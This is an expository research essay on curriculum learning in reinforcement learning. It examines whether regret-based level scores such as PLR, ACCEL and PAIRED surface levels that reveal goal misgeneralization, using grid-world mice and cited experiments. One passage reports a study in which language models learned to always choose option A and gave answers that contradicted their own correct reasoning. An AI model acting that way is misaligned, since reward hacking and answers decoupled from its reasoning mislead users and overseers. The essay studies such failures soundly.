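The low scores at p = 0 come from a sensible precaution against wasting training time on mazes where walls cut off the cheese. True regret is zero on these mazes, so Mead and colleagues require that a good approximation of regret not give unsolvable levels high scores. MaxMC and positive value loss mostly meet this requirement without a special rule, since they are low wherever returns are low. MNA does not, because a critic that overestimates returns would produce a large shortfall in a maze with no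 reachable cheese. Determining whether a level is solvable is often intractable, so Mead and colleagues count a level as "approximately unsolvable" if the agent has never solved it, and set its score to zero.

In one maze the cheese is walled off, and in another it is within easy reach. In both, the mouse runs to the corner on every attempt, waits there and gets nothing. The true regret is 0 in the walled-off maze and 1 in the open one, but the returns are identical, so no score that uses only those returns can be zero for one maze and high for the other.

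Scoring both mazes high would waste training. Suppose that 20% of random mazes are unsolvable and 0.5% are distinguishing mazes on which the mouse always fails, and that it solves all the rest at least occasionally. Then 40 of every 41 mazes it has never solved are impossible. A curriculum that favored never-solved mazes would devote nearly all of its training to levels that can't teach the mouse anything. A designer who cares only about making the agent more capable can reasonably give up the one useful maze to avoid the other 40. Giving it up does much more harm if only mazes of that kind can correct the agent's goal.

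Telling the two kinds of maze apart requires evidence other than the agent's returns. In a simple maze, a shortest-path algorithm can check whether the cheese is reachable. For control problems where some settings may be impossible, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible, and describes the classifier as an approximation of the best-possible-return term in regret. Whether this would help with a proxy goal depends on the classifier's training examples. If its only examples of solvable mazes were ones a corner-seeking mouse had solved, it might well learn that a maze is solvable when the cheese is in the corner.

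### When the critic has learned a proxy too

The table assumes that the critic predicts 0.8 on a level where the mouse gets nothing. The CoinRun critic of Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of mistake, even though it was trained to predict returns. It predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not the level had a coin. In maps of which parts of the image most influenced the prediction, the wall at the end stood out at least as strongly as the coin.

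Imagine a critic in the maze that has made the equivalent mistake. It expects the full reward of 1 whenever the mouse has a clear path to the corner, wherever the cheese is. On the distinguishing level at p = 0, this has opposite effects on different scores:

- Absolute value loss rises from 0.8 to 1, because the outcome is further from the prediction.
- MaxMC falls from −0.8 to −1. The formula uses the critic's prediction as a measure of what the mouse currently earns, so an inflated prediction makes the mouse appear to have no regret at all.
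- Positive value loss stays at 0, because nothing turns out better than the critic predicted.
- MNA also stays at 0. The shortfall is as large as it can be, but the rule for levels that the agent has never solved cancels it.

So absolute value loss detects the failure more easily when the critic shares the policy's proxy, at least for a while. If the curriculum replays the maze, the critic trains on it and learns to predict a return near 0. The absolute value loss then disappears, even though the true regret is still 1. In the original PLR paper, Jiang and colleagues expected value errors to fade in this way on levels too hard for the agent. They saw this as an advantage, because the curriculum would avoid those levels until the agent had learned useful skills elsewhere. But a corner-seeking mouse already has the skills to reach the cheese. More practice on ordinary levels gives it no incentive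 to go to the cheese instead of the corner, so the value error may never come back.

Until then, each failed attempt has a negative advantage, so replaying the maze trains the policy to make the moves toward the corner less often there. If the policy changes enough for the mouse to explore and find the cheese, it gets a reward to learn from. If the critic's predicted return falls to zero before that happens, the advantage also goes to zero, and failed attempts no longer make those moves less likely.

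A perfectly accurate critic doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it predicts p throughout each episode. A success then has an advantage of 1 − p and happens with probability p, so positive value loss is p(1 − p), the same as learnability. A failure has an advantage of −p and happens with probability 1 − p, so MNA is also p(1 − p), and absolute value loss is twice that. MaxMC equals the true regret, 1 − p, but only after a success has been recorded. At p = 0, all four scores are zero. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the main reason such scores work badly in practice. A better critic would remove that noise, but the scores would still miss a mouse that never reaches the cheese.

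The critic and the policy can also learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the critic expected the reward at a permeable wall, but the agent kept walking through it. If the critic's prediction drops at that point, the drop counts as a negative surprise and adds to the absolute value loss. The value loss can therefore be high because the critic and the policy have learned different wrong goals, or low because they have learned the same one. Langosco and colleagues add that even if the critic has learned the true values, the policy may not follow them.

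Max-latest and learnability avoid all of these complications because they don't use the critic.

### When PAIRED's second agent shares the proxy

PAIRED seems able to distinguish levels where the proxy fails from unsolvable levels. If the antagonist reaches the cheese and the protagonist ends up in the corner, the two-agent regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If the cheese is walled off, neither agent can reach it, and the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. The protagonist never has to reach the cheese by luck, because the antagonist's success already shows that the maze is solvable.

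But if both agents go to the corner in the open maze, the score is also 0 − 0 = 0. The network that builds levels gets no reward for this maze, just as it gets none for an impossible one, so its training doesn't encourage it to build more mazes like this one.

The two agents could easily share a proxy, since they normally train with the same algorithm on the same levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned the same wrong goal. A second agent that differs only in its random start therefore offers little protection against a shared proxy.

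The theory of PAIRED also depends on avoiding this case. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist reaches a minimax regret policy at equilibrium if the antagonist and the level builder together form a best response to it. That means they could not do better by changing their behavior jointly. Suppose that both agents seek the corner and the builder always puts the cheese there:

1. The protagonist cannot lower its regret, because it already gets the best possible return on every maze it meets.
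2. The antagonist gains nothing by switching to cheese-seeking on its own, because in these mazes the cheese is in the corner anyway.
3. The builder gains nothing by moving the cheese on its own, because both agents would miss it.

This is an equilibrium because no one can gain by changing alone. It is not a joint best response, because the antagonist and the builder could raise their score from 0 to 1 if the antagonist started seeking the cheese at the same time as the builder moved it. For equilibria where these two don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Two mice sitting in the same empty corner meet that condition. PAIRED trains the antagonist and the builder as separate networks, so nothing ensures that they will change together.

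*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same weakness in general terms. Without coordination, PAIRED minimizes regret only relative to the antagonist's policy, and if the antagonist gets stuck at a local optimum, the adversary can't train the protagonist any further. The antagonist can get stuck this way by pursuing the same proxy as the protagonist. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* adds that the antagonist can end up with no learning signal, which makes the regret estimate poor.

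Lucky successes can raise PAIRED's score, as they do the other scores, because PAIRED uses the antagonist's best attempt. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of reaching the cheese and makes 20 attempts. The antagonist's best return is 1 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%, while the protagonist's average return is 0.1. The expected score is therefore about 0.78, even though the two agents behave identically. If the chance is 1%, the expected score falls to about 0.17, and if neither agent ever reaches the cheese, it is zero. This is the same pattern as for the five scores in the table, except that here two agents have to fail instead of one.

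Dennis and colleagues worried that a single antagonist might stop improving, so they also tried a population of agents, scoring each level by the best return in the group minus the group's average. If one mouse in a group of five seeks the cheese and the others go to the corner, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If all five go to the corner, it is 0. To reveal the proxy goal, the population would have to include agents with different goals, and different random seeds may not be enough to produce them. In their tests, which did not involve proxy goals, the population versions built simpler mazes than the original and transferred less well to new ones.

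Two-agent regret can also be high when no proxy goal is involved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an adversary that appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This inflated the apparent regret. Giving both agents identical forces, as Dennis and colleagues did in their experiments with a simulated hopping robot, prevents this.

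A difference in skill has a similar effect. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED on a car-racing task. The protagonist fell behind early and never caught up, and the adversary kept building simple tracks that only the antagonist could drive. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't manage simple round tracks, although both agents had used the same algorithm and data. The score stayed positive, but it measured a gap in driving ability.

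To close such gaps, Mediratta and colleagues added a training term that makes the protagonist imitate the antagonist. In one version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. They combined this with a bonus for more varied behavior. Two-way imitation worked best in car racing. In mazes with few walls, one-way imitation did better, with an average success rate of 59% on twelve test mazes, against 39% for two-way imitation and 24% for plain PAIRED.

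They did not test how imitation affects a proxy goal, but the formula suggests that one-way imitation can pass the right goal on to the protagonist if the antagonist has begun to seek the cheese. Two-way imitation also pulls the antagonist back toward the corner. If the antagonist goes back to seeking the corner before the protagonist has learned to seek the cheese, the score goes to zero with both agents pursuing the wrong goal. The bonus for varied behavior works against this, since an agent that moves more randomly is more likely to find the cheese by accident.

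## How often do the scores find such levels in experiments?

Only one published study appears to have tested level scores against a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds, each with a proxy goal they knew in advance, and varied how often the generator produced a distinguishing level. They tested true regret and max-latest, and in a side experiment they scored levels by low return alone. They noted that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization, and no such test seems to have appeared since for learnability or for newer scores such as MNA. The evidence on those scores comes from capability studies, which measured how well agents performed a task but not which goal they had learned.

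### Three worlds with a known proxy goal

All three worlds use a 13 × 13 grid in which about a quarter of the squares are walls. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps.

Cheese in the Corner is the maze from the earlier examples. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward. On ordinary levels the cheese lies on the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish gets full reward. Because nothing else about the two objects would make a network prefer the dish, the researchers made the dish easier to learn by marking its position in six layers of the network's input and the cheese's position in only one. Keys and Chests is the game in which the mouse spends a key to open each chest.

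| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Runs per setting | Training steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | 8 | 200 million |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 3 | 200 million |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 5 | 400 million |

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with extra runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, each agent played a batch of 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps. Walls cut off the cheese in some of these levels (about 7% in Cheese in the Corner), so even a perfect agent can't collect it every time. The realistic ceiling is the return of agents that trained only on distinguishing levels.

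The researchers compared five training methods: domain randomization, robust PLR with max-latest or the oracle, and ACCEL with max-latest or the oracle. In the main experiment, ACCEL's editor could change walls and move the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so it could vary a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

By a rough count from the published settings, 200 million steps of domain randomization cover about 1.56 million levels. A 10% share of distinguishing levels is about 156,000 levels, a 1% share is about 15,600, and a 0.001% share is about 16.

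### Where scoring prevented the failure

Domain randomization, which does not score levels, produced goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but separate measurements confirmed that they pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing levels.

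In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to make the failure much rarer, but a designer who took that figure as a general rule would probably have been wrong in two of these three worlds. The result for Cheese in the Corner also roughly indicates how large the tolerance in Theorem 1 can be in practice. At a share of 1%, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses up to 1% of the available reward, and 200 million steps of training did not correct this.

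Scoring lowered the share of such levels needed in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all four scored methods worked at a 1% share, and some worked at smaller shares. ACCEL with the oracle worked at every positive share tested in all three worlds, down to 0.001%.

That last result is striking because the generator supplied so few distinguishing levels. ACCEL drew about one batch of new levels for each batch it trained on, so if 0.001% of new levels were distinguishing, it would have drawn about 16 such mazes in a full run of Cheese in the Corner. The editor could make many variations of each maze but never moved the cheese. The mouse therefore saw the cheese in at most about 16 places outside the corner, yet it learned to find the cheese well in test mazes where the cheese could be almost anywhere.

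Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked whether scoring worked as the theory describes. They compared the share of distinguishing levels among those chosen for training with the share the generator produced. The scored methods chose distinguishing levels disproportionately often, except when they used max-latest in Keys and Chests. This supports the explanation that scoring corrected the goal by putting more of these levels into training, because a general improvement in learning would not have changed the mix of levels.

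### Where scoring failed

According to Theorem 2, a minimax regret policy would be safe however rare distinguishing levels are in training. In the experiments, the methods became less reliable as those levels became rarer. When the generator produced a smaller share of distinguishing levels, the curriculum also selected a smaller share, and each scored method had a threshold below which it pursued the proxy goal again. For ACCEL with the oracle, that threshold was below the smallest positive share tested. PLR with max-latest was the least robust method overall.

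The comparison separates two of the five conditions in the chain from level to score. The oracle scores every failure correctly, so under it any difference between PLR and ACCEL comes mainly from the supply of levels. PLR can only replay levels it has drawn. In these runs it drew two batches of new levels for each batch it trained on, or about 3.1 million levels in 200 million steps. At a rate of 0.001%, about 31 of them would be distinguishing, and the buffer has room for 4,096. ACCEL can fill much more of its buffer by editing the distinguishing levels it has. Switching from the oracle to max-latest tests whether the estimate registers the failure, which is the second condition.

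In Keys and Chests, that switch made ACCEL perform worse than using no scoring. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests, which makes the mouse unlikely to get a high return by luck on distinguishing levels. The mouse can open at most three chests on either type of level, so the best possible returns are similar, but its highest recorded return on a distinguishing level is likely to be far below the true maximum.

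That low record makes the mouse's regret look small. Ordinary levels have more realistic records, so they can outrank distinguishing levels where the true regret is larger. ACCEL then edits the highest-scoring levels, which fills the buffer with more ordinary levels. Domain randomization, by contrast, trains on distinguishing levels as often as the generator makes them. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage here because it let the biased estimates distort ACCEL's training more than PLR's.

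A designer could easily miss this failure, because the same method and score had worked in Cheese in the Corner at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed. That result would have given the designer no reason to expect the score to do harm in a game with several objects to collect.

### Scoring by low return

A corner-seeking mouse gets no reward on a distinguishing level, so the simplest way to find such levels might be to look for low returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. They kept PLR and two versions of ACCEL but replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the current return, so the levels with the lowest returns got the highest scores.

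The agents failed on distinguishing levels and also did poorly on ordinary ones. The buffers quickly filled with levels on which the agent earned nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most shares of distinguishing levels, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The percentage in the buffer fell to about 50% at its lowest as distinguishing levels became more common, partly because walls are more likely to cut off a corner than a square in the middle of the grid.

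The researchers think the main problem was that the agent never received any reward on the selected levels, so it had nothing to learn from. These levels would include solvable ones that it always failed. The result supports the earlier calculation that impossible levels can greatly outnumber useful ones among those the mouse has never solved. In the main experiment, however, the regret-based methods quickly removed mazes with unreachable cheese from their buffers.

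### Longer training and a less prominent dish

In the main comparison, all methods used the same number of training steps, but the scored methods also ran extra episodes to evaluate levels. Their runs in the two cheese worlds took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, twice as long as runs with domain randomization. Some of their benefit might have come from the extra computation.

A longer experiment in Cheese on a Dish suggests that this is unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers trained domain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the original length, and the scored methods for up to 500 million. At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At smaller shares, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization had not reached the level that most scored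 methods reached within 200 million.

The authors conclude that scoring is qualitatively more effective as well as more efficient, but the claim about effectiveness is less certain. At a share of 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps include about 1,200 distinguishing levels. At 0.1%, the first 200 million steps already include about 1,600, and domain randomization had not yet stopped misgeneralizing by then. The longer runs may therefore have failed because they still contained too few distinguishing levels. Settling this would require extending the runs until the totals matched.

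Another test changed how prominently the dish appeared in the input. When the dish took up one input layer, as the cheese did, all methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares. Giving the dish more layers made domain randomization much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse, while the scored methods stayed about as robust as before.

The 1% threshold for domain randomization in this world therefore depends on the researchers' choice of six layers. With fewer layers, domain randomization would have needed fewer distinguishing levels, leaving less room for scoring to improve on it. The share of distinguishing levels that the curriculum selected stayed about the same regardless of the number of layers in the dish. The researchers suggest that extra layers do not stop a curriculum from detecting high regret but may change how the policy responds to the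 levels it trains on.

A distinguishing level therefore helps only if training on it changes the goal. Brown and Young's results suggest that this may be harder once the agent has learned a proxy. They trained 96 agents to reach one colored shape and then a different one. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of such goals could substantially change the agents' final preferences.

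If the same happens in a level curriculum, a distinguishing level that arrives late has to undo more of the agent's earlier learning than one that arrives early. But the comparison is imperfect because each training maze in these 96 runs contained only the current goal object, so the agent lost nothing by keeping its old preference. On a distinguishing level with cheese and a dish in different places, the mouse loses its reward if it goes to the dish. Brown and Young did not use level scores, so their experiments don't show how quickly a curriculum could correct an established proxy.

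### What capability research adds

Rutherford and colleagues examined how the usual scores relate to an agent's success in JaxNav, a simulated navigation task in which a wheeled robot senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner and drives to a target. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. From these they chose 2,500, split evenly into ten groups by success rate, from almost never solved to almost always solved. They ran the agent again on every level and compared its success rate with the level's MaxMC, positive value loss and learnability scores.

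MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often ranked alongside levels it was still learning. A curriculum that uses either score will therefore train the robot partly on levels where it has little left to learn. The researchers suspect that the noise comes from the robot's limited view of its surroundings, which makes returns hard for the critic to predict.

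This is a direct measurement of score quality, but it comes from one agent in one task. In the earlier calculation with a fixed critic, positive value loss rose with success rate. The weak, noisy pattern in JaxNav suggests that real critics can make the ranking less predictable than that calculation implies. Errors in the critic could move a distinguishing level up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to the agent's goal.

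The researchers then tested their own method, Sampling for Learnability, which trains on levels with a high p(1 − p). To measure robustness, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found each agent's worst ones, and ran the agent on those again. With a single robot, all methods did about equally well on average, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels. It also beat the other UED methods when several robots navigated at once. In Minigrid, a standard maze task, most methods performed similarly on hand-designed test mazes, and Sampling for Learnability again did better on the worst random ones.

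One comparison supports the grid-world findings about the oracle. With a single robot, the researchers also trained on the levels with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, after removing unsolvable levels. This score is close to true regret, and training on it was the only method to match Sampling for Learnability on both the worst random levels and a hand-designed test set. When they left the unsolvable levels in, the same score performed poorly. So in both studies, regret worked well for choosing levels when it was based on what was actually achievable, and the problem was the estimates used in practice.

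None of this shows that Sampling for Learnability would correct a proxy goal. The robustness test would probably not reveal the problem either, unless the generator made distinguishing levels fairly often. If one level in 10,000 is distinguishing, the test of 10,000 levels contains one on average. If the agent always fails that level, the level will be among the 100 that make up the worst 1%, and it can lower their average success rate by at most one percentage point.

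Mead and colleagues used a task that looks more like the proxy problem. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk straight to the goal, but in a small subset the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. These rare mazes resemble distinguishing levels because a policy that works in almost all other mazes fails in them.

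The researchers trained agents on 13 × 13 mazes, with eight runs per method, and tested them on hand-designed mazes that all required the key. PLR did extremely poorly with either MaxMC or positive value loss. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly, and the researchers suggest that counting only the final success or failure discards too much information about the attempt. PLR did much better with MNA. Combining MNA with a new generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it gave the best results, but training with this generator took about four times as long. In Minigrid without keys, MNA also did better than MaxMC and positive value loss in both PLR and ACCEL.

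Sampling for Learnability beat the other UED methods in robot navigation but did poorly in mazes with keys, so its strong results in one task are weak evidence of how it would rank distinguishing levels in another. MNA's success with keys is more encouraging because it involves rare levels, but this task did not test goals either. An agent that fails to use the key has the right goal but lacks a skill. While looking for a way around the door, it may pick up the key by chance and solve the maze, after which MNA can give the level a high score. A mouse that waits in the corner has the skill to reach the cheese but no longer explores, so it is less likely to get that first success.

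*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* reports a related difficulty with learnability. A language model wrote new levels for the survival game Craftax, building on earlier levels that the system chose by learnability. The agents achieved a mean return 17% higher than the strongest comparison method, and sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. But each level had its own objective, and the game also paid rewards for simple activities such as eating and gathering materials. Without an extra incentive, agents collected those rewards and ignored the objective. Their success rate was then low, and the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose objective the agent was ignoring.

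The developers solved this by adding a reward bonus for completing the objective, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game. The problem wasn't goal misgeneralization, because the agent was in fact rewarded for the other activities, but it shows that the ambiguity of a low success rate has caused trouble in a working system. The same remedy would not work in Cheese in the Corner, because the cheese is already the only source of reward and doubling its value makes no difference to a mouse that never reaches it.

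### What toy worlds can say about frequency

The grid worlds are well suited to comparing methods because the researchers knew the proxy goal, could classify levels by a simple rule and could compute the best possible return. They could also change the share of distinguishing levels while keeping everything else the same, so it is reasonable to attribute differences in the results to the share, the score or the editor. The experiments show that regret-based scoring can prevent goal misgeneralization where unscored training does not, and that a poor estimate of regret can make the problem worse.

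The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often either outcome would occur elsewhere. The researchers chose the share of distinguishing levels themselves, so the results don't show how common such levels are in a driving simulator or any other task. They also adapted their worlds from ones in which Langosco and colleagues had already produced goal misgeneralization, so counting the successes across these three worlds would not give a success rate for scoring in general.

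The small number of runs also limits precision. If all eight runs of a method in Cheese in the Corner succeeded at a given share, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 31%, by the usual 95% standard. If all three runs in Cheese on a Dish succeeded, it could be as high as 63%. The large differences between methods are informative, but the experiments can't establish that any method fails only rarely.

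The simulations are also very fast, so tiny shares may be more manageable in these experiments than elsewhere. Each run drew more than a million levels, so even a share of 0.001% gave the curriculum a few distinguishing levels. In the original PLR experiments on Procgen, the training set had 200 levels per game. Even at a share of 0.1%, a random set of that size has an 82% chance of containing no distinguishing levels.

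To estimate how often the scores would find distinguishing levels in a realistic task, researchers would need to sample levels from the task's generator and count the distinguishing ones. In the grid worlds, counting them was easy because a program only had to check whether the cheese was in the corner or on the dish, or count the keys and chests. In another task, nobody can write such a check without some idea of what the proxy goal might be.

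## What if the generator rarely or never makes such a level?

A score can only rank levels that the curriculum already has. Distinguishing levels may be missing for any of these reasons:

- The generator cannot express them. If the program always puts the cheese in the top-left corner, drawing more mazes is useless, and someone has to change the program.
- The generator can express them but almost never draws them. Drawing more mazes helps, and so may a generator that learns what to draw.
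- Editing cannot reach them. If a curriculum makes new mazes by changing old ones and its edits change only the walls, the cheese stays where it was.

### Levels the generator cannot express

The designers of a benchmark decide which features differ from level to level. Liu and Chen (2026) describe these choices for two common benchmarks in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of the Minigrid maze, a level is a 15 × 15 grid with up to 60 blocks. The program picks a starting square and a goal square at the start and keeps them fixed, and each edit only adds blocks. They don't specify whether the goal square is the same for the whole run or differs between chains of edits. If it is the same for the whole run, going to that square earns full reward on every level. Agents trained with their method succeeded in 98% of attempts on ten hand-designed mazes,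 which suggests that they had learned more than a single location.

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground. Eight numbers set the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness. The robot is always rewarded for moving forward, with a penalty of 100 for falling. No terrain can show whether the robot has learned to make progress or to reach the far end of the track, because both goals lead to the same behavior on every terrain.

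The table adds three other benchmarks that curriculum researchers use.

| Benchmark | What differs between levels | Does the feature that defines the goal vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid maze, in Liu and Chen's version | Blocks | Edits never move the goal |
| BipedalWalker | Terrain | No, the reward is always for moving forward |
| CarRacing | Shape of the track | No, the reward is always for driving along the track |
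| XLand-MiniGrid | Objects, the rules for combining them, and the task | Yes, each level can set a different task |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints and motors in a two-dimensional physics scene | Positions vary, but the task is always to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one |

Varying a feature rules out only the proxy goals that depend on it. If the goal in a maze moves around but is always a green square, the agent cannot rely on location, but it may still have learned to go to anything green. Good results on a benchmark with a fixed goal are therefore weak evidence that a score would correct a proxy goal.

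The same gap can arise in language-model training. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school math problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other, they shuffled the options. They rewarded models for choosing the correct option in the right format. Every reward was accurate, but in the first version, always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems. If each question counts as a level, that version contained no distinguishing levels, and the zero-regret argument applies.

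They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. But larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family stayed accurate after the same training. Without levels that distinguish the goals, the reward does not determine which goal a model learns, so the outcome depends on the model's tendencies.

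Many of the models that failed could still do the math. In about 66% of its answers, Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong option even though a second language model judged that Qwen's reasoning had reached the right solution. This matches the definition of goal misgeneralization.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to repair the models with 200 more training steps on shuffled questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mismatch between reasoning and answer dropped to under 1%. But two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a general-knowledge test. The test had only 50 questions, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result suggests that adding the missing levels late can repair behavior on those levels and leave the proxy active elsewhere.

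### Levels the generator almost never draws

The earlier estimate that PLR draws only about 31 distinguishing levels when they make up 0.001% of generated levels uses the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues published. A run of 200 million steps contains about 6,100 training cycles, each with two generation cycles on average, and the program runs 256 mazes in parallel. The estimate assumes that each maze holds one new level per generation cycle. This is plausible because each cycle gives every maze 128 steps, the maximum length of an episode.

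On these figures, the generator makes a distinguishing level about once every 195 training cycles. If all 31 stayed in the buffer, they would fill less than 1% of its 4,096 places, so they would get substantial training only if the score ranked them near the top. If only one level in a million were distinguishing, the expected number would fall to three, with a 4% chance of none. At one in ten million, the chance of none would be 73%.

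Levels that combine several features can be rare even when each feature is common. If a distinguishing level needs five independent features, and the generator includes each in 10% of levels, only one level in 100,000 will have all five.

In the experiments of Mead and colleagues, mazes that require the key are rare for a similar reason. The door has to block every route to the goal, and the key has to be within reach. A poor score can make this shortage worse. With 13 × 13 training mazes, agents trained on random levels without any scoring solved 52% of the test mazes, while PLR agents solved 29% with MaxMC and 3% with positive value loss. The generator was the same in all three cases, so PLR probably passed over the useful mazes when it used these two scores.

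Mead and colleagues then trained agents on larger mazes and evaluated them on the same test set. The table shows the share of test mazes solved by agents trained with the MNA score.

| Size of training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | Learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

They attribute the decline of PLR and ACCEL to rarity, since useful mazes become harder to sample as the grid grows. A larger grid probably offers more ways around a single door, but they do not report what share of mazes required the key at each size, so this explanation is an inference. Agents trained at the two larger sizes also got half as many updates and a lower learning rate. Agents trained with the learned generator had the same reductions but declined much less, so shorter training alone cannot account for the gap at 21 × 21.

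The learned generator builds the maze while the agent explores it, so after each addition it can receive the part of the score that the agent's next steps produced. This makes it easier to learn where to put a door or a key than it is for a generator that builds the whole maze first, which gets a single score at the end that doesn't show which of its many choices mattered.

However, this generator learns to produce levels that score highly. Because MNA is zero on levels that the agent has never solved, the generator would get no reward for moving the cheese out of the corner if the mouse had never reached it elsewhere.

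### Levels that editing cannot reach

In the main grid-world experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested three other editors. All four make twelve small changes to a stored maze, but they treat the cheese differently. Two can redraw its position as the generator does, placing it on a random square with probability α and in the corner otherwise, where α is the generator's share of distinguishing levels.

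The third column below gives the approximate chance that an edited copy of a distinguishing maze is still distinguishing when α is 1%. These figures follow from the editors' rules and don't account for walls that cut off the cheese.

| Editor | What happens to the cheese | Copy still distinguishing | Can create distinguishing mazes when α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | It never moves | 100% | No |
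| Binomial | Each of the twelve edits has a 1 in 12 chance of redrawing its position with the generator's odds | 36% | No |
| Constant | The last edit always redraws its position with the generator's odds | 1% | No |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves it to a random square | Nearly 100% | Yes |

In line with this pattern, the constant editor did worse than the identity editor, and the binomial editor fell in between. The constant editor can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one, but it turns 99% of the copies of a distinguishing maze into ordinary ones. When distinguishing mazes were this rare, keeping one already found helped more than a small chance of making another.

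When the generator supplied no distinguishing levels, only the unrestricted editor prevented goal misgeneralization. It filled the buffer with distinguishing levels under both the oracle and max-latest. It represents an editor that can explore all levels, regardless of what the generator tends to draw. Its designer needs to let edits move the cheese, but doesn't need to know that the mouse is heading for the corner.

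An editor that can make the right changes can still fail if a distinguishing level is several edits away, because each intermediate level has to score well enough to stay in the buffer. Suppose one edit puts a locked door across the only route to the goal, and a second edit has to move the key within reach. After the first edit the maze is unsolvable and its MNA score is zero, so it will probably leave the buffer before the second edit can happen. This may partly explain why ACCEL did worse than PLR in the larger key mazes, although Mead and colleagues did not test this explanation.

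### Cheese that moves only a little

A generator may vary the right feature over too narrow a range. To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the rare mazes in Cheese in the Corner so that the cheese could appear only within a c × c region around the corner. With c = 1 the cheese is always in the corner, and with c = 13 it can be anywhere. They then tested the trained mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

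Domain randomization did poorly at every region size. The scored methods selected the restricted mazes more often than the generator drew them, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to find cheese anywhere in the maze. A generator may therefore not need to cover every situation the agent will face, as long as it breaks the link between the corner and the reward.

However, narrow variation leaves other proxy goals in place. If the cheese is always within three squares of the corner, a mouse that searches that area gets nearly full reward on every training maze. The result also depends on the method, since not every scored method succeeded.

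Even when the cheese could appear anywhere, the agents did not always learn to find it everywhere. The researchers took one trained mouse for each combination of method and share of distinguishing levels, and tested it on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in the cheese's position. Mice trained with the better methods collected the cheese in more places, but some mice failed when it was on particular squares. An average over random test mazes can hide these failures.

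### Generators with a wider range

The obvious remedy is to vary every feature of the levels, but hand-written generators rarely do this because someone has to think of each feature and write code for it. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes the code for each Craftax level. That code sets the starting state, some of the rules and the goal, so this generator can change things that a hand-written one would keep fixed.

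Whether the generator makes such a level depends on how the system steers it. The language model receives a description of an earlier "parent" level, along with the agent's success rates. A level can become a parent only if the agent solves it at least half the time. If the model happens to write a level on which the agent pursues a proxy goal and always fails, that level cannot become a parent, and its learnability of zero puts it at the bottom of the replay ranking. The system may request more variants of the failed level's parent, but the language model gets no signal that the failed level exposed a wrong goal.

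This system also gives the agent an input that identifies each level's goal. The agent then has less need to guess the goal from other features, but the designers must be able to state every goal in a form the agent can read.

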